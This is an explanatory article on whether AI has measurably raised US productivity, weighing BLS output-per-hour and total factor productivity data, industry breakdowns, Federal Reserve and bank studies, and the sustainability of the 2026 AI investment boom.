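The 2025 figures come from Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), two trade publication articles that repeat BLS releases. Newsroom America reported the first estimate for the second quarter of 2026.

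Output per hour also grew at a 4.9 percent rate a year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, from Britain's Productivity Institute. But it was only 1.9 percent higher than in the third quarter of 2024, and growth dropped to 1.8 percent in the next quarter.

Comparisons with the same quarter a year earlier are steadier. They show productivity growth of 1.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, 2.5 percent in the fourth and 2.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That is faster than in the 2010s, but growth didn't rise sharply during a year in which AI models became much more capable.

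The institute's *Q1 2026* review puts the current trend in productivity growth at 2.5 percent a year, up from less than 2 percent between 2009 and 2019. It also describes a flaw in the data on hours. BLS corrects its job counts with state unemployment insurance records, which leave out unauthorised immigrants. If those records missed an extra 0.5 percent of workers in some year, measured hours would be 0.5 percent too low and measured productivity growth about half a percentage point too high. The review says the error may have grown in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't establish its size.

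### What total factor productivity adds

A data centre boom can raise output per hour by adding equipment, but total factor productivity (TFP) excludes that effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP in private nonfarm business grew 0.8 percent in 2025. Output rose 2.6 percent, capital input 2.7 percent, and labour input, which covers hours and skills, 1.1 percent.

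Output grew 1.5 points faster than labour input. Capital grew 1.6 points faster than labour, and the 1.7 percent growth of capital and labour combined implies a weight for capital of a little over a third. Extra capital therefore explains roughly 0.6 of the 1.5 points, and TFP explains the rest.

A rise of 0.8 percent is unremarkable, since Jones and Tonetti put average TFP growth in private business since 1950 at 1.2 percent a year. TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, as businesses were adopting generative AI. Apollo, which published *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data*, also credits AI investment with 65 percent of GDP growth. These findings are compatible because investment in AI can drive GDP growth even if using AI has not measurably raised productivity.

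Industry figures also show little sign that AI is already making office workers much more productive. If it were, one would expect the number of improving industries to grow, and law, finance or software to lead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* on 20 November 2026. According to a summary by Targeted News Service, total factor productivity rose in 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, with wholesale trade in the lead. BLS reported increases in 13 of 21 industries for 2024.

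Output per hour rose 4.4 percent among US wholesalers and 2.9 percent among retailers in 2025, as both produced more in fewer hours. Software that predicts demand and robots that fetch boxes could have contributed, but the BLS figures don't separate their effects from those of better management or strong sales. The figures also stop at the end of 2025, so they miss most of the period in which AI agents have been able to carry out long assignments. They could understate gains in services, too, if price indexes miss falling prices.

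### Did AI cause the pickup?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff (2026) find that AI's effects on national productivity "appear to be small so far" and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects developments before generative AI spread. TFP growth slowed after 2023, which supports their view because the best recent year came when few companies used AI for much. They finished most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, but quarterly figures are volatile, so one quarter is a weak reason to change the conclusion.

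Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. For now, most companies use it little or not at all.

Light use of AI would be hard to see in the statistics even if it helped. If people used AI for 5 percent of their working hours and finished that work in 20 percent less time, output per hour in the whole economy would rise by about 1 percent. Spread over three years, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, much less than the typical revision to a quarterly productivity figure.

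Data on the industries that use AI most are more informative. Soto and colleagues divide the economy into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services) than in the others. But this was also true before AI was widely used, and the gap has stayed fairly constant. A widening gap would be stronger evidence that AI is the cause.

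The most hopeful evidence comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose by 13.70 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 percent in the economy as a whole, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026).

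The sector employs only 1.8 percent of American workers but produces about 5.6 percent of GDP. Multiplying this share by the sector's 13.70 percent growth rate gives a contribution of roughly 0.8 points, more than a third of the national gain. At the sector's average growth rate since 2010, 7.68 percent a year, the contribution would have been about 0.4 points. The acceleration therefore added about 0.3 points to national growth, half of the 0.6 points that AI would have to supply.

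It is less clear that AI was the reason, because the information sector has not sped up proportionally more than the economy as a whole. National output per worker grew by an average of 1.22 percent a year over the same period, so the recent 2.17 percent was about 1.8 times its usual rate, the same ratio as in the information sector.

The sector also sells AI. Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. If a law firm buys AI but produces the same amount of legal work, the information sector's output rises and the law firm's value added falls by the same amount. Output per worker in the information sector jumps because data centres need few staff, but the country hasn't become more productive. Fast growth in the sector is partly evidence that AI sells well, but the growth argument needs evidence that AI makes its buyers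 more productive.

Morgan Stanley attributes 83 percent of recent productivity growth to 12 of 64 industries, but productivity growth is often this concentrated. Total factor productivity rose in only seven major industries in 2025, so by the same calculation those seven account for more than 100 percent of the national gain, and the others reduced the total. Morgan Stanley's finding would suggest that AI contributed to the growth if the 12 industries used it much more than the other 52 and their productivity hadn't already been growing fastest before it arrived.

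In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed managers at typical US firms and found that use of AI was widespread but shallow. The managers believed AI had raised productivity and expected further gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, more than from cost cutting. This fits poorly with an argument that starts from falling costs, although new products can raise output just as well.

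### Busier equipment, more equipment and delays

If AI explains little of the pickup, one other explanation may be that companies are using their existing equipment more heavily. A bakery that fills its oven completely instead of three-quarters full gets a third more bread from each batch, and may need hardly any extra staff. Output per hour rises, and so does TFP, because BLS measures how much equipment a business has, not how heavily the business uses it.

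The third quarter of 2026 fits this explanation. GDP grew at a rate of 4.3 percent while employers added only 63,000 jobs a month, according to Reuters, a pace that adds up to less than half a percent of the labour force over a year. But AI could have produced the same combination. It takes time to tell the two explanations apart, because the bakery's productivity gain disappears when orders fall and its oven is half empty again, while a gain from AI should remain. Fuller use of equipment can explain a few strong quarters better than several strong years, because it can't raise productivity further once the equipment is running at capacity.

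Additional equipment accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.5 percentage points by which output grew faster than labour input in 2025, and some of that equipment is for AI. This gain continues only while companies add capital faster than labour, and they have to replace servers after a few years.

Slow adoption and reorganisation could explain why AI's effects aren't yet visible in the data. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) gives the example of electricity. American factories began to adopt it in the 1890s, but it didn't overtake steam until around 1920, and the change wasn't complete until the 1940s. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings around them.

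Measured productivity can even fall at first. Suppose 10 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI. The firm sells 10 percent less per employee that year, and its measured productivity falls because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. Later the firm sells more with the same staff, and its productivity looks better than it is. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

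A delayed effect could explain why AI hasn't raised productivity yet, but it can't explain a pickup that began before companies used AI. Supporters of the delay argument could also use it to excuse any disappointing figure, unless they say what they expect to see and when. AI should in any case spread faster than electric motors did, since a law firm can start using a new model without altering its building.

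### Can the investment continue?

Companies plan to spend far more on AI than they have so far. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) collects analysts' estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend $892 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027. In September 2025, analysts expected $465 billion and $495 billion for those years. Because the estimates roughly doubled within a year, the current ones deserve little confidence and could prove too high or too low.

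These totals include spending outside AI and outside the US. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, with much of the rest in warehouses and delivery. But the totals exclude what the companies spend on renting data centres built by others.

Goldman Sachs expects the boost to growth to fade. According to 方, the bank forecasts that spending by the largest cloud companies will peak as a share of US GDP in the fourth quarter of 2026, so the effect on growth will be greatest around the turn of the year. This is hard to reconcile with the estimates in Slok and colleagues, which imply that spending will grow by 27 percent in 2027, several times faster than GDP. It also seems inconsistent with Goldman's forecast, reported by Reuters, that US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property will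 rise from an annual rate of more than $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year later.

The forecasts may conflict partly because they cover different companies and kinds of spending. EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects global AI investment's share of GDP to rise fastest in the first half of 2027. Spending can keep rising after that but add less to growth each quarter if each increase is smaller than the last.

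Investors have become more nervous. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November and closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Investors worried about financing, returns, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Goldman published its $1.4 trillion forecast six days after the worst of the decline and considers the election a limited risk.

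Companies can keep building when their share prices fall, but lower prices make it harder to raise money just as AI companies are relying more on debt. Slok and colleagues show that AI accounts for a growing share of US corporate borrowing. Borrowing is also getting more expensive. On 8 December, Reuters expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main interest rate by a quarter of a point the following day, to between 4.00 and 4.25 percent.

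A quarter-point rise in interest rates adds little to the cost of investing in chips. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6 percent to buy chips that last five years. It has to earn $2 billion a year to replace them, plus $600 million a year to cover the interest. The rate rise adds $25 million a year. The company's main risk is that customers won't pay enough for what the chips produce.

Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* finds that AI has so far brought American companies outside technology no financial benefit. AI may still be useful to them if competition has forced them to pass their savings on to buyers, but the productivity figures should then show an improvement, and they don't yet. Companies that see no benefit in their finances or productivity may cut their spending on AI, however low interest rates are.

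If the AI investment boom ended, part of the fall in spending would be on imports rather than US production. For example, if investment fell by a third from $1.4 trillion, and 60 percent of it was imported, domestic production would fall by about $190 billion, or roughly half a percent of GDP. Losses on shares and loans could make the damage much larger, because households would then spend less and banks would lend less.

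Slok and colleagues estimate that AI investment will average 1.9 percent of US GDP between 2022 and 2029, compared with 2.3 percent for the railways between 1865 and 1890 and 1.1 percent for telecommunications between 1996 and 2003. If the AI boom ended in a crash, what it left behind would be worth less than what earlier booms left, because most of the money spent on a data centre goes on chips, which are out of date within a few years. Trains kept running on the tracks for decades after many railway companies had failed, and telephone companies could still use the fibre-optic cables from the 1990s long after the telecommunications crash.
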